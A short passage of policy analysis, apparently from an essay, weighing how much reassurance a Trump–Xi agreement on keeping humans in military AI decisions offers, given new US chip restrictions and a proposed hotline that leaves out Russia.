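The agreement between Trump and Xi offers little reassurance so far, because each government can see what the other is doing. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said afterward that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A Chinese leader who feared falling permanently behind would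 give the chip restrictions more weight than the promise of a hotline. The hotline would also leave out Russia, which European governments blame for recent sabotage.
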